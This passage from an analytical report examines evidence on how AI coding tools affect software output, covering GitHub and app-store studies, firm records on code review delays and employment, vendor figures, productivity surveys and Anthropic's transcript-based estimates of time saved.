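With these values, a tool that produced unlimited code but helped with nothing else would also raise releases by only about 9%, so autocomplete would already have achieved nearly all the gain possible from faster typing. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which fits the model only if they help with later stages too. Their gains in files, commits and pull requests support this, since all were well above what the model predicts from the extra lines alone. The limit on the gain in releases can therefore rise as tools take over more of the process.

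The estimate of σ is less certain than the close fit suggests. It depends heavily on the first step, where autocomplete's gain drops from 228% for lines to 51% for files. In the model, a steep early drop implies that human effort is scarce, but wordier code would also cause one. Demirer and colleagues think this is less of a problem for autocomplete because developers accept or reject each suggestion, though developers can still accept wordy code. If the calculation starts from files instead of lines, σ = 1, which implies no ceiling, fits the remaining four results about as well as σ = 0.25.

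The result also depends on assuming that human effort is fixed, but developers who finish coding early can spend the saved time on review. The researchers call the model highly stylised and the exercise suggestive. A σ below 1 is plausible for software, but 0.25 is closer to an illustration than a measurement.

### Do the results confirm Amdahl's law?

It is tempting to put the study's totals into Amdahl's law. If 2.8 times as many commits means a task speedup of S = 2.8, and 1.3 times as many releases means an overall speedup of 1.3, then:

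P = (1 − 1/1.3) / (1 − 1/2.8) = 0.36

The ceiling would be 1 / (1 − 0.36) = 1.56. A coding share of 36% fits the earlier estimate of 30% to 40% for agents. The match is mostly a coincidence, because other measures of coding give different answers:

| Measure used for S | S | Implied P | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 17.3 | 24% | 1.32 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 36% | 1.56 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 38% | 1.63 |
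| Commits, without autonomous agents | 2.45 | 39% | 1.64 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because the figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents too. But none of these figures measures task speedup, because GitHub records what people submit but not how long they work. If developers spent twice as long coding because they enjoyed their new agents, commits could double without any gain in speed. If the true task speedup was only 1.5, the same increase in releases would imply a P of 69% and a ceiling of 3.25.

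Commits also vary in how much work they represent. Demirer and colleagues found that the average number of lines per commit did not fall after adoption, which is some evidence that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But if AI-written code takes more lines to do the same thing, a commit of the same length may accomplish less.

The calculation is also inconsistent. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of tasks, so each release should need as many commits as before. Releases rose by a factor of 1.3, so commits should have risen by the same factor, however fast coding became. Instead, they rose by a factor of 2.8. The extra commits must have gone into larger releases, projects without releases or work that added little, so the mix of tasks changed. The results support the general idea that gains in coding exceed gains in finished software, but they cannot be used to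 calculate P.

### More new apps, but no more use

If AI helps people finish more software, more software should reach the public. By early 2026, more than 5% of all commits to public GitHub projects carried Claude Code's name. Merged pull requests and new projects on the site had both risen above their earlier trends since early 2025, pull requests by more.

Demirer and colleagues also counted new products in four online stores. The clearest rise was in Apple's App Store, where new apps went from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, new apps had long been declining and reached a low of about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, but that rise began in 2024, before agents were common. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no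 acceleration.

Total use of new apps and extensions did not rise. The total number of ratings (for Apple) or downloads (for Google Play and Chrome) that each month's new products received in their first three months stayed roughly level for Apple and Google Play and continued an earlier decline for Chrome. A growing share of new products found almost no audience. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

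The researchers offer two interpretations but can't distinguish between them with their data. The additional apps may be worse, because AI makes it easy to publish something without the testing and polishing that would make people want it. Or they may be as good as earlier apps but compete for the same limited attention, since faster coding does not give users more time to look for apps. In the second case, the bottleneck is outside software production.

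Demirer and colleagues also argue that the figures rule out a subtler benefit, in which people switch to new apps that suit them better without using more apps in total. That seems too strong. If the number of new Apple apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise by a third. Three months is also a short time for an app to become known.

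The store figures have a larger gap because they cover only new products, and much of professional developers' work is improving existing software. If the bank adds its download feature to an app it launched years ago, the store gains no new app. The figures also omit software that companies build for their own staff, so private company data are a better place to look for gains in such work.

### Cursor's short-lived boost

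Faster coding can also create more work later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It identified adopters by Cursor's configuration files and compared them with 1,380 similar projects using difference-in-differences. Most adopters were small, with a median of three contributors.

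In the first month, the projects made 55% more commits than they otherwise would have and added three to five times as many lines. Two months later, the gains had disappeared. Over the whole period after adoption, the average increase was 29% for lines added and 3% for commits, though the increase in commits could be due to chance.

The effects on quality lasted. Warnings from a program that checks code for likely faults rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%. Most of the increase came from there being more code. After adjusting for size, the number of warnings was no higher than expected, but the code was still about 9% harder to understand by that measure.

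He and colleagues also found that projects with more warnings and more complex code added fewer lines the following month, which suggests that the early burst slowed later work. However, they estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's benefit. They think the speedup more likely faded because many developers got frustrated and stopped using the tool. Projects kept some of their extra speed in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files, though developers may also be more likely to edit these files when they are busy. The early burst resembles those after projects adopted Docker and GitHub Pro, so some of it may have nothing to do with AI.

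A lasting gain of 3% in commits is very far from the 109% that Demirer and colleagues found for interactive agents. Several differences between the studies could contribute:

- He and colleagues followed projects, while Demirer and colleagues followed people. A developer who uses an agent to start three new projects makes more commits in total, even if the old project gets no more than before.
- He and colleagues compared adopters with other projects in the same months, and some of those probably used AI too. This would make Cursor's effect look smaller.
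- Many of the projects adopted Cursor before the better models of 2025 were available.

The contrast is a reason not to treat 109% as the gain a team should expect on its existing product.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive forced the company to withdraw it, and users did not get it back until 1 July. Most of those who had switched to Fable 5 went back to Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption to test whether better models lead to more finished work, comparing the two models as used by the same people. This avoids a common selection effect, in which better developers adopt better models first.

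Fable 5 solved 80% of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models fix faults in real software, and Opus 4.8 solved 69%. Hua followed 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days and 8,908 who used only Opus 4.8. With Fable 5 available, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied five model upgrades in 2026, after which the merged share changed by −0.9 points (confidence interval −1.9 to +0.2).

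This share had little room to rise, however, because developers were already merging about 95% of their pull requests within a week before the upgrades. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors made 95% of the merges themselves, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from anyone else. The typical pull request was merged within half an hour. A merge in these projects mostly shows that the author was satisfied, so a model that wrote better code, or wrote it in half the time, could leave the merged share unchanged.

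The number of merged pull requests is a better measure of output because it has no upper limit. Across six upgrades, developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more per week than those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This result is consistent with no gain, but also with a useful one, since six successive gains of 10% would compound to 77%. Hua also compared only the week before each upgrade with the week after, which gave developers little time to change how they worked, so the study's title overstates its evidence.

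Hua could also see only a small part of what the developers did. The main analysis required pull requests to name the model in their description, and only about 1% of merged pull requests made with Claude Code do. The developers who lost Fable 5 opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before its release, so they don't seem to have slowed down. But most of those pull requests didn't mention Claude, and some developers may have switched to another company's agent.

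Hua attributes the lack of a difference to developers mostly giving agents tasks that the older model could already do. If so, a model with a higher benchmark score would help little until developers gave it harder work, and there was no sign in their pull request descriptions that they had. This explanation is compatible with the 1.8-fold speedup from Fable 5 in METR's pilot, because METR set the task, while the developers in Hua's study chose their own work.

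## Company records: output, code review and employment

Most software companies write never appears in public repositories. Chen and Stratton, two economists at Harvard, studied it using private records from 718 firms. Firms that adopted coding agents wrote 30% more lines of code, but their finished work rose by at most 12% and may not have risen at all.

### What the records contain

The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software that shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The data cover about 700,000 workers and 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. Jellyfish combines personnel records, calendars, activity on code-hosting services such as GitHub, and logs of who used Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. It also collects data from Jira, which teams use to list and track their work.

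Jira calls each piece of work an issue, and a whole project or feature an epic. The bank's download feature might be an epic, with separate issues for the date format and for joint accounts. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Chen and Stratton measure software output by the number of resolved issues and epics. Teams resolve an issue once its code is running in the live product, which is a later stage than the merged code most vendors count.

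A count of issues would understate the gain if each issue covered more work once teams had AI. To check, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average prediction didn't change, which largely answers that concern. The count still misses work that nobody enters in Jira, such as an internal dashboard that a developer builds in a spare hour, and it doesn't measure how much each issue was worth to customers.

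### Comparing early and late adopters

Chen and Stratton use a version of difference-in-differences for firms that adopt at different times. If one bank adopts an agent in January and another in July, the second is the comparison for the first from January to June. Many of the comparison firms probably had AI assistants already, so the estimates for agents are closer to the gain over older tools than to the gain over no AI.

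The method assumes that without adoption, early adopters, late adopters and firms that never adopted would have followed similar trends. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by pointing to how companies buy software. Companies gather information, get security and legal approval, and run a small pilot. The time this takes varies between firms for reasons that may have little to do with how fast they are growing.

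This argument is good for two firms that both want the tool and get it a few months apart, but weaker for firms that never buy it. A firm could also rush its legal checks because it is about to start a big project, and its developers would then have written more code even without the tool. If a firm reorganises its teams when it brings in AI, the estimate combines the effects of both changes.

Other errors would make AI's effect look too small. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, an earlier post on the Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from a firm's first use of a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. Any developers already using AI through personal accounts would have been counted as non-users until then.

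Evidence would be more convincing if firms had less control over when they adopted the tools. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) takes this approach, using GitHub's records to compare firms with earlier and later contract reviews. A firm is less likely to time a contract review to suit its next project than to time adoption that way.

### More code, and at most 12% more output

These are Chen and Stratton's estimates of the change after a firm adopts each type of tool:

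| Measure | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Resolved issues and epics | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

All three increases in coding after agents were statistically significant. After assistants, only the increase in commits was.

The estimates are at the lower end of those from other research, probably because they average over everyone at a firm, including developers who never used the tool. If only half of the developers used agents, the increase among users could be about 60%.

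A result that isn't statistically significant can still be compatible with a useful gain. For agents, Chen and Stratton's estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12% of its average level. A firm that used to resolve 100 issues a month might now resolve 100 or 112, but probably not 130. In a firm with 200 developers, a 12% gain would be like having 24 more of them.

Some headlines misreported this upper limit as a finding of no gain, including Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). The article itself correctly reports that the change in resolved issues was not statistically significant.

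A gain below 12% is also roughly what Amdahl's law would predict. If 30% more code meant that coding went 1.3 times as fast, and coding was 35% of the job, the overall speedup would be 1.09. With a coding share of 20%, it would be 1.05. These figures are rough because lines of code are a poor measure of speed. Still, output could have risen this little even if nothing after the coding stage had slowed down, so the evidence for a bottleneck has to come from the reviews themselves.

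AI also does not seem to have changed the mix of developers' work much, at least in the period before agents. For their earlier post, Chen and Stratton classified about 17 million Jira issues from 500 firms. They called a task "AI-exposed" if, like changing a user interface, it involved coding and needed little knowledge of the company. Such tasks made up 54% of a worker's monthly total before AI, and adopting assistants raised that share by one percentage point. Developers finished these tasks faster but did not move on to planning and strategy, although some advocates of the tools had predicted they would.

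This small shift gives a rough idea of how readily developers substitute coding for other work. The rise from 54% to 55% means that exposed tasks grew by about 4% relative to the others. If AI had made the exposed tasks 10% faster, the elasticity of substitution (σ) would be about 0.4. The 10% is only an assumption, and managers, rather than developers, often decide who works on what.

### Longer reviews and more revisions

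The clearest sign of a bottleneck in code review is that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49% after firms adopted agents, according to figures from Chen and Stratton's paper that Slashdot reproduces. Reviewers left 35% more comments per pull request, and the share on which they asked for changes nearly doubled.

Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, reports that reviewers asked for changes on 13% of pull requests before agents and 25% with them. At those rates, if a firm went from submitting 100 pull requests a month to 123 with agents, the number accepted without changes would rise from 87 to about 92. The firm would be submitting 23% more pull requests, but only about 6% more would get through without changes.

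Firms responded by spreading code review among more people, and the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14%. Nearly 80% of firms had also tried AI review tools by March 2026, but these tools were involved in only 10.8% of pull requests, so people still did most of the reviewing.

The increase in comments is the weakest part of the evidence, because AI tools wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% rise includes those comments, they could account for most of it. For every 100 comments before agents, the same number of pull requests would now receive 135, about 31 of them written by AI, so human reviewers would be commenting hardly more than before.

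The 49% figure includes the time a pull request spends waiting as well as the time people spend working on it, so it can't be used as the growth in review time in the extended version of Amdahl's law, which counts hours of labour. Output falls if reviewers have no time to spare and pull requests pile up, or if extra reviewing takes hours away from other work. A longer wait doesn't reduce output by itself, because developers can work on other features in the meantime.

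### Quantity and quality in Chen and Stratton's model

Chen and Stratton explain their results with a model in which AI changes both the amount and quality of code developers submit. Reviewers have more to read when developers submit more code, and each pull request takes more work when the code is worse. Either effect can create a bottleneck that keeps faster coding from raising output.

A simplified example, which is not their own set of equations, shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the bank's reviewers can do 100 reviews a week. Developers submit 80 pull requests, and 13% of these need a second review, so the reviewers do about 90 reviews and everything gets merged. Agents then raise submissions by 23%, to about 98:

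| Situation | Reviews needed | Reviews possible | Pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 90 | 100 | 80 |
| More code, same quality | 111 | 100 | 88 |
| More code, 25% need a second review | 123 | 100 | 80 |
| The same, with 14% more reviewing | 123 | 114 | 91 |

If quality stays the same, the bank merges 10% more pull requests even though its reviewers can't keep up, but that gain disappears if a quarter of the pull requests need a second review.

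Pipeline Mag argues that adding reviewers would not solve the real problem, which is poor drafts. It quotes Chen and Stratton as writing that if AI acts through quality, relief "would require improvements in the technology itself". That seems too strong as advice to a firm. In the example, extra reviewing raises merged pull requests from 80 to 91 despite the worse code, but it costs more than getting better code in the first place.

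It is also unclear whether the code got worse. The size of pull requests did not change significantly, so reviewers weren't asking for more changes just because they had more to read. But firms may have raised their standards. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company began to require senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits had caused outages. On one project, the only senior engineer who could approve changes had time to look at the junior engineer's work about once a week. A rule like this lengthens reviews of good code as well as bad. Because outages prompted the rule, though, part of the delay may still result from earlier failures of AI code.

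### Other explanations from Jellyfish

A preliminary version of the research, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, also found no significant increase in features, but Jellyfish described it quite differently. Jellyfish reported that pull requests were moving through development pipelines faster and that code quality did not seem to be suffering. The descriptions most likely differ because the earlier work mainly covered assistants, which add a little code at a time while the developer watches.

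Jellyfish lists code review among several possible bottlenecks, but also suggests other reasons faster coding might not produce more features. Developers may spend the saved time on testing or on tidying old code. Firms may be using AI on low-risk work such as old bugs rather than on important features. It may also be too early to see the full effect. If developers are testing better, some of the benefit will appear later as fewer failures, which a count of resolved issues would largely miss.

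Jellyfish has a commercial interest in this subject. It advises managers to find out where work gets stuck, and its software is designed for that purpose. Chen and Stratton state that Jellyfish checked their paper only for confidential information, not for scientific content.

### Employment

If AI lets developers produce the same software in less time, firms could employ fewer of them. Some companies have announced layoffs that they attribute to AI, and others have announced more hiring. Chen and Stratton measured total employment from LinkedIn profiles and engineering employment from the number of active workers in Jellyfish. Neither changed significantly after firms adopted assistants or agents.

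For agents, the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment and 13.8% in engineering employment. The limit on total employment still allows a large cut in engineering jobs. In a firm with 1,000 employees, 200 of them engineers, a 2.9% fall in total employment is 29 people. If they were all engineers, that would be 14.5% of the engineering staff. The firm could therefore have cut one engineering job in ten without contradicting either result.

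Total employment can stay the same while the mix of jobs changes. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* separates three ways AI coding tools affect a firm's need for workers. The firm may need fewer hours for the software it already makes, it may decide to make more software, and it may move tasks between roles or between junior and senior staff. The work added by making more software could offset the hours saved. If tasks move between junior and senior staff, junior developers could lose their jobs while firms hire more senior ones to review code.

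Chen and Stratton's method would also miss a slowdown in hiring across the whole industry. If firms without agents stop hiring because they expect to need fewer developers soon, the comparison subtracts that change as if it would have happened anyway. Firms also tend to adjust staff slowly, and the records end in March 2026. The results are good evidence against large job losses at firms soon after they adopted agents, but they don't predict what will happen once the tools improve or firms fix their review process.

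### Figures from the software industry

Several companies publish larger datasets than academic researchers can, or publish them more often. All of these companies sell something to the firms they write about, and none of the figures in this section comes from an experiment.

| Source | What it sells | Data | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faros AI | Engineering analytics | Company records | Correlation |
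| DORA (Google) | AI models and cloud services | Survey of nearly 5,000 people | Correlation and opinion |
| DX | Tools for measuring developers' productivity | Survey of 121,000 developers | Self-reported time savings |
| CircleCI | Automated building and testing | 28 million automated runs | Trend over time |
| GitLab | A platform for writing, reviewing and releasing code | Survey of 1,528 people | Opinion |

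The Faros AI figures most resemble Chen and Stratton's. According to Dubach, the company found in June 2025 that heavy use of AI was associated with 21% more completed tasks, 98% more pull requests, 91% longer reviews and 9% more bugs. Developers were opening about 64% more pull requests for each completed task (1.98 / 1.21 = 1.64), which could mean that they split work into smaller pieces, redid more of it or wrote more code that nobody needed. The increase in bugs is less alarming if the figures for bugs and tasks are both per developer, because bugs per task then fell by about 10%.

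Faros AI's 21% increase in tasks is well above Chen and Stratton's limit of 12%. Both results could be right, because Faros AI looked at teams that used AI heavily, while Chen and Stratton averaged over whole firms. But those teams may also have been faster to begin with, or may work on newer products with less old code to slow them down. Faros AI's comparison can't separate these differences from the effect of AI.

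DORA, a research team at Google, studies how well organisations deliver software. Its 2025 report linked AI use to higher throughput (faster or more frequent changes) and to more instability, such as changes that fail and need urgent repair. Scientific American reports that 90% of the nearly 5,000 people surveyed used AI at work. The survey therefore mostly compares heavier AI users with lighter ones, and the two groups may differ in many other ways.

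However, about 40% of the teams in DORA's research combined high throughput with high stability, according to the blog post *The bottleneck AI coding assistants moved rather than removed*. The post concludes that these teams already had good ways of checking code before AI arrived. That is plausible, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether the checks or the AI came first.

DX found that the time developers reported saving with AI had levelled off. It suggested that the bottleneck had moved from individual coding to coordination within teams, but its figures don't measure coordination directly. A reader reasonably asked what evidence there was that individual coding had ever been the bottleneck, and the author largely agreed that it had never been the only one. Reported savings could also have levelled off because the people who benefit most had already adopted AI, or because developers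 had forgotten how long work used to take.

CircleCI's records are closer to finished work. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* reports that automated runs to build and test code rose by 59%, but the median team's activity fell by 7% on the main branch, where teams keep the code they intend to release. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded. The contrast between the first two figures suggests that a minority of very active teams accounted for much of the growth and much of the new code stayed in side branches. CircleCI did not compare teams with and without AI, so something other than AI could have caused the change.

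In GitLab's survey, 85% of respondents said AI had shifted the bottleneck away from writing code, IT Brew reports. GitLab sells tools for the later stages of software development and stands to gain from that belief. Still, the answers are consistent with the records from 718 firms and with Demirer and colleagues' finding that releases on GitHub increased less than commits.

### How a firm could measure its own speed

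Averages from other firms are of limited use to a manager deciding whether to pay for an AI tool. The software consultant Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed*, proposes a method that a single firm could use. It adapts METR's randomised trial to a team's normal work:

1. The team agrees on two ways of working, one with AI and one without, and practises both. Any other improvement, such as quicker decisions about requests, applies to both.
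2. Someone estimates how long each task will take before anyone knows whether it will involve AI.
3. The team assigns each task at random to one of the two ways of working.
4. After each task, the team divides the actual time by the estimate.
5. The team compares the two sets of ratios.

If tasks done without AI typically take three times as long as estimated, and tasks done with AI take one and a half times as long, AI has made the team twice as fast. This holds even when the estimates are inaccurate, as long as they are off by the same proportion on average in both groups, which random assignment ensures when there are enough tasks.

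Mixing the two kinds of task over the same months also avoids a problem with before-and-after comparisons, in which the effects of other changes can be mistaken for those of AI. Shore has talked to managers who introduced AI while also putting developers in closer contact with business experts, which makes teams faster with or without AI. With his method, both groups of tasks benefit from such changes.

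The main practical difficulty is that a team needs many tasks to detect a speedup. If the ratios commonly vary by a factor of two in either direction, a team would need about 16 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold speedup. For a speedup of 1.25, it would need about 150 of each, though comparing developers with themselves would reduce this somewhat. A small team could take a year to finish that many, and the AI tool would have changed several times by then.

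Estimates can also affect how long the work takes. Shore uses data from the video game *Star Citizen*, whose makers published their estimates and actual times. About a sixth of the 112 tasks took exactly as long as estimated, and almost none took less. Shore interprets this as work expanding to fill the time available. If developers with AI finish early and then polish their code until the estimate runs out, the trial will understate the gain. Hiding the estimates from the developers would help, but in many teams the developers make the estimates themselves.

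Like other trials that randomise tasks, this one would miss delays in a shared review queue, because they affect tasks with and without AI alike. A firm too small to randomise whole teams could at least time each task until release and record review times separately. Developers may also refuse to work without AI, as METR found. Comparing a lot of expensive AI with a little cheap AI, as Shore suggests, would make them easier to recruit, and is now the more useful comparison for many firms.

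Even a well-run trial measures only speed. Shore defines productivity as the value a team produces divided by the money it spends, so the price of the tool also matters. If AI helps a team deliver 10% more equally valuable work but raises its costs by 15%, the firm gets about 4% less value per dollar.

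## Surveys and chat transcripts as measures of time saved

Few firms will spend a year randomising which tasks their developers may use AI for. It is much easier to ask people how much AI helps them, or to have an AI model read their conversations with it and estimate how much time they saved. Neither method measures how long the work takes without AI, which the worker guesses in a survey and the model guesses in a transcript study.

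### Imagining the same month without AI

Suppose a survey asks the developer at the bank how much faster AI made last month's work. The developer knows roughly what they finished, but has to imagine doing it without AI, including the errors they would have made, the documentation they would have read and the colleagues they would have interrupted. They also have to decide which work to use for the comparison. Without AI they might never have built the internal dashboard, so they could estimate the time for the same tasks, for the tasks they would have chosen instead, or for anything equally useful to the bank.

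People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, even just after doing the work. In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. Someone who has used AI for everything since then has even less recent experience of working without it. METR is still optimistic that carefully chosen questions can produce useful answers.

### Three times as fast, at most twice as valuable

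Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, and the rest included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 people who had founded or managed something. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. One question was about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. Three others were about value, which METR defined broadly as whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable:

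- How many months would the respondent have needed, without AI, to deliver "equally valuable work" to last month's?
- How many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, would the team have to hire as a replacement?
- What fraction of the value would the respondent have produced without AI?

The median answer for speed was 3, and the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR had expected a bigger gap, because people take on some tasks, like the bank developer's dashboard, only when AI makes them quick. Its example is an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The academic's gain in speed is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work. By the same arithmetic, someone who spends less than three hours of a 40-hour week on such work could report a threefold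 gain. New tasks seem to be common. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a survey of Claude users, respondents most often reported gains from doing things they had not done before.

METR asked about value in several ways, partly to see whether people would contradict themselves. Someone who says last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say they would have produced half as much value that month without it. The answers to those two questions differed noticeably, although the value measures were moderately correlated. METR also expected the question about copies to get larger answers, since splitting work among several people is inefficient, but it found no clear sign of this.

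METR scored each respondent for anomalies and removed ten of the original 359, although about two thirds had at least one anomaly. The most common was reporting shares of working time that added up to at least 150%, so survey estimates of the share of time spent coding may also be unreliable. Consistent answers can be wrong too, because a respondent who firmly believes that AI doubles their output will give matching answers to all three questions.

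The sample is a bigger problem. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have thought more about AI, or had stronger views on it, than those who did not. METR's own staff, who responded at a much higher rate, reported the lowest gains in value of any group. Because they knew about the 2025 trial, they may have corrected their answers, or overcorrected them. They may also do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they corrected their answers.

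As another check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary. METR considers this weak evidence of large gains, because a Claude model had guessed the salaries and some respondents offered more than their whole pay. An employee also has little reason to pay for extra output that belongs to the employer, but some reason to pay for more pleasant work. METR suggests that a future survey could take AI away from some respondents for a month, so that their answers had consequences.

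### Seven reports of tenfold gains

METR looked in detail at the seven respondents who gave answers of ten or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public work that two of them had done with AI, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions of what agents could do did not match its own experience. One respondent did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this had increased speed or quantity more than value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

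METR could not confirm any of the seven answers it examined, but the check was informal, and valuable work is not always public. The typical answer may also be less inflated than these, because METR chose to examine the largest ones. If people make random errors when they estimate, the largest answers will tend to include the largest errors.

### What developers think time savings miss

A much larger survey, at the bank BNY Mellon, found far smaller time savings. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,989 responses from the bank's developers about GitHub Copilot. About 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with the tool, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week, or under 2.5% of a 40-hour week. OpenAI's respondents reported saving about an hour a day, and two thirds of Atlassian's reported saving more than ten hours a week.

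The tools and jobs differed, but the answer options may also have affected the results. At BNY Mellon the highest option was "2+ hours per week", so a developer who saved ten hours would choose the same answer as one who saved two. Respondents can also infer from the options what a normal answer is. A developer who had no idea how much time they had saved and picked the middle of the five options would have reported 31 to 60 minutes.

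Satisfaction was a poor predictor of time saved, with a correlation of only 0.34. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied although they saved at most half an hour a week, while more than 100 who saved over two hours were neutral or dissatisfied.

To find out what else mattered, Chen and colleagues interviewed 11 developers and managers at the bank. Besides speed, the interviewees talked about whether they could solve problems without asking colleagues, how frustrating and tiring the work was, and how easily others could review their code. They also raised two longer-term concerns that earlier frameworks such as SPACE leave out: whether developers keep building expertise, and whether they still feel that the code is theirs. One pointed out that a developer who wrote most of a program knows where to look when it breaks. Another worried that new staff would simply accept code that works. If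 a developer saves an hour this week but loses three next year because nobody understands the code, a survey of weekly savings will probably count only the hour saved.

Another interviewee said that writing tests and documentation could take an hour with Copilot instead of a day. This is compatible with the modest survey results. Copilot would save seven hours of an eight-hour day on such a task, but if the task comes up once every two months, the average saving is less than an hour a week. The interviews can't show how large any of these effects are, and the study did not cover agents, but the interviews give a firm a more useful list of things to ask about.

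### How a model estimates time saved

Transcript studies can include people who wouldn't answer a survey, because every conversation leaves a record. Anthropic's claim that Claude cuts the time for a typical task by about 80% comes from *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory. Tamkin and McCrory had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how many hours a competent professional with the right knowledge and tools would need to do what Claude had done in each. Claude also estimated how many minutes the user had spent, including time to think, read the answers and check them.

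By these estimates, the tasks would take 1.4 hours on average without AI, and an 80% saving reduces that to about 17 minutes. The savings varied widely. One kind of curriculum planning went from 4.5 hours to 11 minutes, while checking diagnostic images took only 20% less time.

Claude could not see what users did after they left the conversation. Suppose someone finishes a task with Claude in 17 minutes, five times as fast as by hand, but then spends another 25 minutes correcting the result. The task has taken 42 minutes, which is only twice as fast. For this reason, Anthropic says its figures probably overstate current gains somewhat. It also notes that randomised trials have mostly found smaller savings.

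To test the estimates of time without AI, Tamkin and McCrory gave Claude the titles and short descriptions of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their hours. Claude's estimates ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' advance estimates did, even though only the developers knew the code. The correlation with recorded time was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers.

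But Claude could rank tasks well without estimating their hours accurately. For example, a model that doubled the true length of every task would rank them perfectly. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, and its estimates were too high more often than too low. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes estimated several years of human work for programming tasks, and used medians to limit the effect of such answers. The test covered only software and did not check the other half of the calculation, the time people spend with AI.

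### From chats to the whole economy

Tamkin and McCrory then estimated what these savings would mean for the American economy. They matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a database of occupations and the tasks they involve, and weighted each task by its share of working time and wages. METR condenses the calculation to two numbers. People regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of work by wages, and 80% less time means that those tasks go five times as fast:

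Gain = 0.11 × ln 5 = 0.11 × 1.61 ≈ 0.18

METR describes this as a gain of roughly 17%. Anthropic assumes AI will take ten years to reach everyone. Spread over that period, the gain would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, doubling its recent rate.

The logarithm comes from assuming an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, which means value rises by a factor of S^P. Here that is 5^0.11 = 1.19, and the natural logarithm of 1.19 is about 0.18. Amdahl's law would give 1 / (0.89 + 0.11/5) = 1.10 with the same inputs, so the assumption about σ accounts for almost half of the gain.

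Anthropic (2026) dealt with this problem in the January edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude. It also allowed for tasks that Claude fails to do, and added data from businesses that build Claude into their own software through its programming interface (API). These are the resulting additions to annual productivity growth, in percentage points:

| Assumptions | Chats | API |
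|---|---|---|
| Original method (σ = 1, no failures) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both changes | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Anthropic's formula keeps workers' division of time fixed, which at σ = 0.5 happens to make it identical to Amdahl's law. METR's two numbers therefore also give about 0.9 points a year when put into Amdahl's law.

Anthropic's allowance for failures is probably too small. It multiplied the (logarithmic) savings on each task by Claude's success rate, which is about two thirds for chats. This counts a failure as no gain, but people also lose the time they spent trying. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 20 with AI, and one attempt in three fails, so the user has to do the whole task by hand. The average time is 20 + 100/3 = 53 minutes, which makes the task 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic's method would give 2.9. Using 1.9 for all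 the tasks reduces the gain at σ = 1 from 1.2 points a year to 0.7. Anthropic's method is more reasonable if failed attempts are still partly useful, or if people use AI only for the parts of a task it does well.

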